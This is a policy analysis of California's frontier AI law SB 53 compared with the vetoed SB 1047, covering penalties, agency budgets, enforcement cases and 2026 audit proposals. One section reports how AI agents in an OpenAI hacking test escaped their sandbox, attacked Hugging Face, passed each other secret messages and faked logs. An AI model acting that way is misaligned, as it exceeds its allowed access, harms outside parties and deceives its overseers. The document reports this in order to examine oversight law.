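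If the federal government required developers to report similar incidents to a federal agency within ten days, and Cal OES designated that rule, Tamarack could stop reporting to Cal OES by declaring that it would follow the federal rule. If it then broke the federal rule, it would also violate SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a broader arrangement, in which companies that followed federal or international frameworks would be treated as complying with state regulation.

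### What the Attorney General does

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. A large frontier developer may have to pay if it does not publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own framework, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its framework. The law exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million.

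The Attorney General cannot seek penalties under SB 53 from smaller frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act, while one with $600 million in revenue could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the same conduct.

SB 53's maximum penalty is far below SB 1047's, which was 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. But SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 does not, so a company can be fined for ignoring its own safety framework even if no harm results. The three trade associations objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

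The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum penalty by 50 deaths and got $20,000 per life. This misreads the law, which penalizes companies for failing to disclose, report or follow a framework, rather than for causing deaths. Victims could still sue under other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place. The lower maximum matters more for its effect on deterrence, since $1 million is a small sum for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

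The Attorney General would also find it harder to discover violations under SB 53 than under SB 1047. Under SB 53, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify each redaction. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full safety protocol on request. SB 53 only requires developers to keep the redacted information for five years, so the Attorney General would have to get it through other investigative powers or a lawsuit.

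Employees may fill some of this gap. They can report dangers and violations through the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. From 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on these disclosures.

### What CDT and GovOps do

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, CDT must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It must also consider whether companies can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These last criteria closely match the ones the Working Group proposed for choosing a threshold.

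CDT can recommend broader changes than GovOps could have made under SB 1047, including an entirely different test for coverage, such as one based on what a model can do. But its recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a new bill. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, and frontier models can change a great deal in that time.

The final law only partly meets the Working Group's request for thresholds that could adapt, because it requires a yearly review of the definitions but doesn't require anyone to update them. Leaving that decision to legislators gives companies more certainty, since no official can extend the law to them by regulation.

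GovOps hosts a 14-member consortium on CalCompute and has no part in overseeing developers. The consortium must design CalCompute, estimate its cost and recommend how to run it, if possible within the University of California. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The members are unpaid. GovOps must send the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium dissolves once it has done so. None of these provisions takes effect until the legislature funds them.

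### Where the work of the Division and the Board went

The table covers the tasks that different versions of SB 1047 gave to the Division or the Board.

| Task in SB 1047 | Who does it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Change the compute threshold | Legislature, with annual advice from CDT |
| Approve or reject another agency's regulations and guidance | Nobody |
| Write safety guidance for developers | Nobody |
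| Accredit auditors or set standards for them | Nobody; SB 53 requires no audits |
| Receive safety protocols | Nobody; large developers publish their frameworks |
| Receive annual certifications of compliance | Nobody; SB 53 requires none |
| Review developers' certifications and publish a summary | Nobody |
| Receive incident reports | Cal OES, within 15 days instead of 72 hours |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Cal OES, as combined information in an annual report to the legislature and governor |
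| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Nobody, though Cal OES may forward incident reports |
| Obtain customer records from computing clusters | Nobody; SB 53 puts no duties on clusters |
| Write guidance on AI emergencies | Nobody |
| Appoint committees on AI emergencies and open-source AI | Nobody |
| Draft model jury instructions | Nobody |
| Charge developers fees | Nobody |

SB 53 also created work that SB 1047 had not given to the Division or the Board. Cal OES receives the summaries on internal use and can designate federal rules, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

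Many of the tasks disappeared because SB 53 dropped the duties that created them. Without compulsory audits, for example, nobody needs to set standards for auditors. Developers still have to write safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, but no state body gives guidance on what a good framework contains or compares companies' frameworks. The law relies on researchers, journalists and competitors to do that from the published versions.

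### Support for the final version, and what critics thought it gave up

Anthropic, which had never fully supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Anthropic and several competitors already published safety frameworks, so the law would add little to their work. Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. This is a good argument for the law, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making its competitors follow practices it had already adopted.

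Critics were most disappointed by the loss of audits. The Working Group had argued that developers alone could not fully understand their technology's risks and that society needed independent assessments. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, so a company that hardly uses them could comply by saying so. Verification therefore depends mostly on voluntary testing and whistleblowers.

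The September amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December that earlier drafts had covered contractors and board members as well as employees. The final law's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that the sponsors had tried to find a balance.

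SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger has not yet caused any harm. The article also understated this protection when it claimed that the law usually protects whistleblowers only after somebody has been hurt. An engineer outside the safety team who warned of the same danger might not be protected, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about the company's framework.

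Woodside defended the law as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators decide what to regulate next. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said the law was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law. In November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

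## What have the existing agencies spent and done under SB 53?

California's 2026-27 budget provided just over $3 million and eleven positions to carry out SB 53, and most of the money went to the Department of Justice. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a portal for incident reports, but its first report to the legislature is not due until January 2027. In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and Cal OES told legislators that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the incident anyway and sued OpenAI in November.

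### Estimates and budgets

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state never had to fund the Frontier Model Division or the Board of Frontier Models. The trade associations' warning of tens of millions of dollars is little help for estimating the Division's cost because it included CalCompute, and a public computing cluster costs far more than a small office. The funding for SB 53 is a better guide because some of the tasks are the same.

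In August 2025, SB 53 still made the Attorney General responsible for incident reports and audit summaries as well as lawsuits. DOJ told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that this would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff in its Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute. It could not give the committee a breakdown, but it planned to use contract workers because the deadline was short.

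The amendments of 5 September then moved incident reporting to Cal OES. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, estimated that Cal OES might need "low millions of dollars annually", and possibly another significant sum to set up the reporting system. It estimated that the Department of Technology's (CDT) yearly recommendations would cost perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars. DOJ's costs were now unknown, but would start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired staff to bring cases.

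In January 2026 the governor requested less than this for Cal OES and much more for DOJ. According to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the legislature approved both requests in June and also gave CDT a manager and some temporary help.

| Agency | Estimate, August 2025 | Estimate, September 2025 | 2026-27 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | None; the bill gave it no role | Low millions a year | $618,000 and two positions |
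| DOJ | $2 million a year and eight staff | Unknown; at least low hundreds of thousands if it hired staff | $2.2 million and eight positions |
| CDT | None; the bill gave it no role | Perhaps hundreds of thousands a year | One manager, plus $360,000 for one year |

DOJ therefore got the eight positions it had wanted when the bill still made it the main recipient of developers' reports, even though Cal OES had since taken over that job. DOJ may have expected investigations to take up most of the staff's time, or it may have reused its earlier request.

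Cal OES's request for SB 53, by contrast, did not match the costs that legislators had seen while they debated the bill. In the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 5 March, committee staff compared the governor's requests with those earlier estimates and found that Cal OES's other requests were roughly in line with them. The governor's administration explained that late amendments had kept Cal OES's SB 53 costs out of the earlier analysis.

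That is true of the August analysis, which covered a version of the bill that gave Cal OES no duties. It is less consistent with the September floor analysis, which included a rough estimate for Cal OES. Assembly members could have known before the final vote that the office might need millions, though not that the governor would ask for $618,000.

Whether $618,000 is enough depends on what Cal OES is supposed to do with the reports. If the five companies that counted as large frontier developers when Newsom signed the law each send a summary every three months, Cal OES will receive 20 a year, which two people can read. Judging whether a developer has underestimated the chance that its model will evade the company's monitoring is much harder, and SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to do it. According to the budget, the money is for ways to submit incident reports and summaries. The budget also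 mentions the annual report to the legislature, but not testing models or investigating companies.

The same budget gave Cal OES slightly more, $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations. The comparison is a little unfair, because California has hundreds of cities and only a few frontier developers. Cal OES also received $717,000 for other AI work under a different law, to write a guide for sharing information between cybersecurity and AI specialists. The governor's budget gave the office 1,914 positions, including two for SB 53.

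All the money for SB 53 comes from the General Fund, so taxpayers cover the cost. Under the versions of SB 1047 that included the Division, developers would have paid fees for much of this work. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the new positions didn't begin until the fiscal year started on 1 July, six months after developers had to start reporting incidents. These figures are the amounts the agencies are authorized to spend by the end of June 2027.

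None of these sums pays for CalCompute. Its planning group cannot start without funding, but its report is due by 1 January 2027. Even if GovOps had received its $2.5 million on the first day of the fiscal year, it would have had only six months to bring together 14 members, design a computing cluster and work out the cost.

### What Cal OES and CDT have done

Cal OES handles SB 53 through the state's cybersecurity centre. Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence. Large developers can also use the portal to send their summaries of risks from internal use. The page lists no opening date for the portal, so it is unclear whether it was ready when the reporting duty began.

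A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to report a theft of model weights, but it is less clearly suited to reports that a model has deceived its developer or helped someone work on a pathogen. Cal OES would probably need outside advice on those reports.

There are few published results so far. Cal OES's first annual report is not due until 1 January 2027. The agency can write regulations only to accept federal standards, and with no comprehensive federal AI law, it has had little to accept.

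At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her doubt is reasonable for incident reports and internal risk summaries, which developers submit confidentially. It applies less to safety frameworks, because large developers have to publish them and anyone can check whether they have.

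There is also some doubt about which models the law covers. Soon after Newsom signed it, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it. In federal tests, however, DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training methods could also bring dangerous models under the threshold.

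CDT is supposed to deal with this problem, but its first recommendations are also due on 1 January 2027. Its new manager and temporary staff had six months from the start of the fiscal year to prepare them. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", though CDT can only recommend changes and the legislature has to pass them.

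In the March agenda, Senate staff also discussed Cal OES's replacement of the state's 911 emergency call system. Cal OES had expected to finish in 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million, but it had spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now planned to finish in 2030. The staff wrote that its earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". This is weak evidence of how Cal OES will perform under SB 53, because rebuilding a telephone network is very different from reading reports about AI. It is more relevant to the annual report, because legislators will depend on Cal OES for an honest summary of documents they mostly cannot see.

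### The Attorney General's cases

Bonta began building up his office's AI expertise before the SB 53 money arrived. In February 2026 he said he was creating an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January. SB 53 does not deal with such images, but the new programme may be the closest thing California has to a specialised AI oversight office, and the governor does not control Bonta.

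The OpenAI case is closer to SB 53's subject. Bonta opened an investigation after the break-in, and in the autumn he subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He sued on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices and alleged that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were.

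The second allegation resembles SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But California's unfair competition and false advertising laws already let the Attorney General sue any business that misleads the public, so the lawsuit alone is not evidence that SB 53 gave him a new power. He also did not need an SB 53 report to learn of the attack, because both companies had announced it.

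The lawsuit could lead companies to publish less about future incidents, if they see that a public account leads to a subpoena and then a lawsuit. That risk strengthens the case for compulsory reporting, because a company that has to report can't protect itself by staying quiet. OpenAI, though, would have struggled to keep this incident secret, because the victim had already published its own account.

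### What the Carnegie study found

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators decide on stricter rules. The lead writer, Scott Singer, and another of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the 2025 Working Group report that recommended this approach. The guide therefore partly reflects the views of people who helped design the approach on how to make it work.

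Even so, they list some basic decisions as still open more than ten months after the law took effect: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how to sort incident information by urgency. They think early choices on these points will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Existing bodies can deal with two of these. CDT can advise the legislature on coverage, and Cal OES can decide which reports to read first. The level of detail in safety frameworks is harder to settle, because SB 53 gave no agency the job of writing guidance on them. Each developer can decide how much detail is enough, unless the Attorney General persuades a court that it has left out something the law requires. The Division could have settled this through guidance, as could GovOps under the final version of SB 1047, with the Board's approval.

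Ziosi and colleagues also write that SB 53 "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" about risk. This is generous, given that Cal OES cannot inspect a developer or demand more information from it. They seem to recognise part of the problem, since they want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say more should follow.

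The later jobs of people who worked on the study also suggest how hard it may be for the state to hire specialists. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The best test of SB 53 so far came from an incident at OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the incident in July 2026, largely from the company's own account. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. It used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and turned off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

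The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. They could reach one internal service, which downloaded software packages from public collections. The break-in then went roughly as follows:

1. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the download service and exploited it.
2. They gained wider permissions and moved from one machine to another inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
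3. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, might have the answers to the test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly by using stolen credentials, and reached a production database (one that the company uses for its live service).

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Several days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own test. According to KQED, the problem was that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company's servers.

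More details came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. Mission Local reported that the agents (copies of the models working on their own) had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The researchers could investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI admitted that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the models did than of whether OpenAI was careless.

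Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. Mission Local wrote that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

### The incident under SB 53

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI was on the San Francisco Public Press's list of large frontier developers, so the need for a report depended on whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident.

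| Kind of incident | What happened | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights that injures someone | The known target was a database, and there were no reported injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack on their own, but the known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that kills or injures someone | OpenAI lost control of the models, but there were no reported injuries | No |
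| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents faked logs and left each other secret messages | Arguable |

Much of this result comes from the legislature's September 2025 amendments, which limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The rule on loss of control therefore did not cover a model that broke out of a test and attacked a real company without hurting anyone.

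The rule on deception doesn't require an injury, but it excludes what happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This lets a developer test whether a model will deceive it without having to report every positive result. KQED concluded that the exclusion expressly covered the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nothing in its account suggests that it wanted to find out whether the models would fake their logs.

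The better reading is that the exclusion did not apply. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test is bound to encourage models to get around security controls, but the models were supposed to defeat the defences in the exercise, and they went on to defeat those of OpenAI's own network.

The harder requirement is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a reasonable official could decide either way on whether it did. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, both of which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents also worked together and hid some of their activity. But they were trying to steal the answers to a test, and Hugging Face stopped them.

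Snow spoke a few weeks before METR and Redwood published their report, so there was less public evidence of deception at the time. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company had a cybersecurity problem. That is true, but it does not address the point about faked logs. If the attack did count, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline would have been around early August.

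The developer, not Cal OES, first decides whether it has to report, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million if he disagrees. Unless a court rules otherwise, it is more accurate to say that SB 53 is unclear about the OpenAI case than that the law excludes it.

Even if there had been a report, the public would have learned very little, since Cal OES might not have mentioned it until the anonymised annual report in January 2027.

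Other parts of SB 53 may fit the case better. If OpenAI promised secure testing in its published safety framework and did not provide it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident. Cal OES may also have had some warning from the company's confidential summaries of internal risks.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

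### The incident under SB 1047

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this, so his claim is worth checking against the bill's final text.

The models would first have had to count as covered models. OpenAI's most capable models probably passed both the compute threshold and the cost test. One of them was unreleased, but that would not have exempted it, because the bill applied from before training began.

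The event also had to happen in one of four ways, and this one fits at least two. The models attacked Hugging Face without any user requesting it, and a technical control failed when they got out of the sandbox. OpenAI turned off the safety filters on purpose, so that would not have counted as a failure. SB 1047 had no general exclusion for evaluations.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report, though Wiener sounded more certain than the wording allows. The most difficult requirement is that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a disastrous cyberattack on infrastructure. While hundreds of agents had internet access and nobody at OpenAI was controlling them, they could have attacked something more important than a company that stores AI models. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed an existing risk, because its models were just as capable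 the day before, but capability is only part of the risk.

OpenAI would have had 72 hours to send that report to the Attorney General. If those 72 hours had started when the company connected the attack to its test, Bonta would have heard about it at about the same time as everyone else. The bill would have helped more if OpenAI had known enough in May to report the hijacking of the German website, because the state might then have had a warning several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

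If the Attorney General had proved that a violation of SB 1047 led to the theft of credentials or damage to Hugging Face's property, the maximum penalty would also have been higher, at more than $10 million compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Some supporters of SB 1047 think it might have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

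These claims are plausible but hard to test. OpenAI might not have finished its first annual audit by July, and its auditor would still have had no state rules to work from. An audit would have been more useful after the attack. The auditor would have had to examine whether OpenAI had met its legal duties, whereas METR and Redwood had to agree not to examine the company's safeguards or its response.

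### What the Board could have done

The Board of Frontier Models would have had no formal role in the OpenAI case, because the final version of SB 1047 directed incident reports to the Attorney General and gave the Board no power to investigate.

The board would also have been very new. By July 2026, six months before the first regulations were due, it might have had nine members and some drafts to review. If the governor or the Senate had been slow with appointments, it might not have had enough members to vote.

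The Board could have been more useful in the months after the attack. GovOps would have been preparing its first safety guidance, and could have added advice on how to isolate a model during a hacking test. One Board seat was for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, who would have been well placed to object if GovOps had left this out. Developers would have had only to consider the guidance, but an auditor or a court could later have asked why a company had ignored it. SB 53 set up no similar process, and after the summer's incidents Newsom had to order state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

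The Frontier Model Division would have had more to do than the Board, since it would have received the incident reports and published anonymised versions. An anonymised report of the attack on Hugging Face would have added little to what the two companies had already published. A report of the German website's hijacking might have mattered more. If OpenAI had reported it in May, the public could have learned that an AI developer had lost control of its agents well before Reuters connected OpenAI to the hijacking in September.

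## Which oversight powers were proposed again in 2026, and for whom?

In 2026, California officials again proposed three ideas from SB 1047: outside audits, a way to shut models down, and wider reporting of incidents. They also proposed powers that SB 1047 did not contain, including emergency orders by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Two of the measures are law, but neither appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The stronger powers are still recommendations or bills.

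| Measure | What it does | Who holds the power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up state approval of private organisations that assess AI safety | GovOps | Law |
| AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their conduct | GovOps | Law |
| Executive order of 18 September | Sets deadlines for both laws and commissions advice on stronger ones | GovOps, consulting Cal OES | In force |
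| GovOps report of 18 November | Recommends compulsory standards, testing, shutdown powers and a possible cap on self-improving AI | "The state" | Recommendations |
| AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Would put evaluators inside large developers, speed up incident reports and allow emergency orders | Cal OES for emergency orders; the state would assign evaluators | Bill |

### How the state would approve auditors

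Newsom signed two AI bills in September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 deals with "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess how safe an AI model or system is. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI companies comply with California law.

*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes two levels of checking. Any AI auditor could apply a minimum compliance standard, which covers what the law already requires. Independent verification organisations, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors", could also apply an "advanced safety standard", meant for models that go well beyond the legal minimum.

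Suppose Tamarack, the fictional company from the earlier examples, has published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. A registered auditor could check whether Tamarack followed the framework, but Tamarack would pass easily if it had promised very little. An independent verification organisation could examine Tamarack's model itself and judge whether its risks were acceptable, given how people were likely to use and misuse it.

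Under the July text, an auditor that wanted this higher status would have had to show that it could:

- assess a model's safety, reliability and security;
- identify foreseeable risks from its development, use and misuse;
- verify that the level of risk was appropriate and would stay that way;
- decide whether the model needed monitoring after release;
- employ people with enough technical expertise; and
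- manage its conflicts of interest.

A state commission would have written the detailed criteria, and a state agency would have decided which auditors met them. The commission would also have written procedures for removing auditors from the registry. Grounds for removal included misleading reports, poor records and conflicts of interest.

This resembles the accreditation scheme that the Frontier Model Division would have run. In both designs, the state approves the people who check AI companies. But SB 1047 briefly required an accredited auditor's certificate before release, and the July text of SB 813 had no comparable requirement. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, described the framework as voluntary, so Tamarack could have chosen not to hire anyone.

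A company might still have volunteered for an audit because it could help in court. Under the July text, if somebody sued over harm from a model, the existence of an audit would have been relevant to the case but not conclusive.

### The commission that GovOps seems to have replaced

As it stood in July, SB 813 would have created a public body called the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. It would have been part of the Business and Consumer Services Agency, a new cabinet-level agency for business regulation and consumer protection that was due to open on the day of the hearing.

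The commission would have done some of the work planned for the Division, such as publishing safety standards and revising them as the technology changed. It would not have received incident reports or supervised developers. A company would not have been liable merely for ignoring its standards.

The bill originally let the governor appoint five of the commission's seven members. Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, wanted the legislature to appoint a meaningful share so that no branch of government had undue influence. McNerney agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The governor would still have appointed four members, a majority like the one he would have had on the Board of Frontier Models. Unlike the Board, the commission had a seat for the Attorney General or a representative.

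Legislators seem to have dropped the commission before Newsom signed the bill, as they had dropped the Division in August 2024. The July text created the commission in section 8898.1 of the Government Code. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, does not mention a commission and cites the same section for GovOps's duty to publish application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

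The change may have saved time, because the July text gave the state until 1 July 2027 to establish the commission, which would then have had to write its criteria. But GovOps may have to write the criteria without the academic, the accountant and the representatives of workers and civil society who would have sat on the commission.

### What the industry said about approved auditors

CalChamber opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, it noted that people use AI in fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. It argued that no seven people could match the expertise of established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

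The committee suggested giving the commission more staff or letting working groups draft the standards. The bill also required the commission to start from existing standards, which would have made the job more manageable. CalChamber's objection applies at least as well to GovOps, whose departments mostly handle the state's own administration.

CalChamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or closer to binding rules. If they were rules, it wanted the commission to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires state agencies to publish proposed regulations, invite comments and justify the result. This was a good objection, and it would have applied equally to the Division's guidance in early 2024. The committee suggested that McNerney tie the adoption of standards to the Act.

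TechNet noted that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar schemes and warned that companies might face incompatible sets of best practices. It also argued that California was already negotiating audits of frontier models through two other bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. The committee described both as companion chatbot safety bills, so the overlap was smaller than TechNet suggested.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, argued that a standing body could update its standards, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The July amendments addressed TechNet's complaint more directly. They directed the commission to align its standards with existing ones where practicable and to let companies reuse similar audits. If Tamarack had already paid for the annual audit that an Illinois bill would require of large frontier developers, it might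 have been able to use the same report in California.

In their letter against AB 1405, the trade associations said they wanted AI auditors to be certified professionals with a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and legal responsibility for misconduct. They described the current market for AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". The committee saw this as a reason for the state to act, because California had repeatedly considered requiring AI audits without having a system for deciding who could carry them out.

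The two laws partly meet these demands. A registry can exclude bad auditors, but it cannot teach people to audit well, and a company has little reason to pay for a demanding assessment that it can legally avoid.

Anthropic's position changed much more than the trade associations'. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the committee, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse their release if they failed to meet high safety standards. That power is much stronger than any the Division would have had. He suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. Anthropic's letter 22 months earlier had suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years.

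Anthropic also proposed that independent evaluators see a developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. It suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on the company they were assessing. That would deal with a weakness in schemes where the developer hires its own auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

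### What Newsom ordered in September

After AI models from leading developers broke out of test environments and attacked other companies, Newsom ordered GovOps to meet two deadlines, the May date for the verification criteria and 1 December 2027, which appears to be for the auditor registry. Both fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's administration will have to meet them.

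The order also told GovOps to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026, after consulting Cal OES and national experts. GovOps had to examine whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organisations on site for regular audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
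- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works; and
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those reported that summer.

An executive order can direct the governor's own agencies, but this one put no new duties on developers. Tamarack would not have had to install a kill switch or admit an auditor unless the legislature changed the law.

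The order would have given private organisations a lot of influence, because they would have verified developers' documents against standards that an independent verification organisation had itself "determined to be adequate". SB 1047 would have left the rules for auditors to GovOps and the Board.

In the order, Newsom also reused a figure from his 2024 veto message, that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. He had used it to introduce his worry that SB 1047 would hold back innovation, but the order paired it with a claim that innovation was "fully compatible with common sense regulations".

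### Did the order revive parts of the vetoed bill?

Kuang (2026) reported in the CalMatters article *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of the measures had been part of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. This is largely right about the ideas but less so about their legal force.

The kill switch most clearly matches SB 1047, which required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. SB 53 has no such requirement. Newsom's version adds ongoing checks by an outside organisation, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have examined compliance once a year.

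The wider definition of incidents is also close to the one in SB 1047, which would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The order goes further on audits, because SB 1047 did not require auditors to work inside the company.

Newsom did not revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or its penalties based on the cost of training. The order's four topics also left out the Board and the duties on computing clusters. Newsom asked for advice on changing the law, so the article overstates the order by referring to new "rules" in its headline and new "regulations" in its summary.

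Like SB 53, the order is in some tension with Newsom's 2024 complaint about regulating models by size, because all four changes concern frontier models or frontier developers.

### What GovOps recommended

GovOps published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its expert advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main recommendations, several of which go beyond the questions in the September order.

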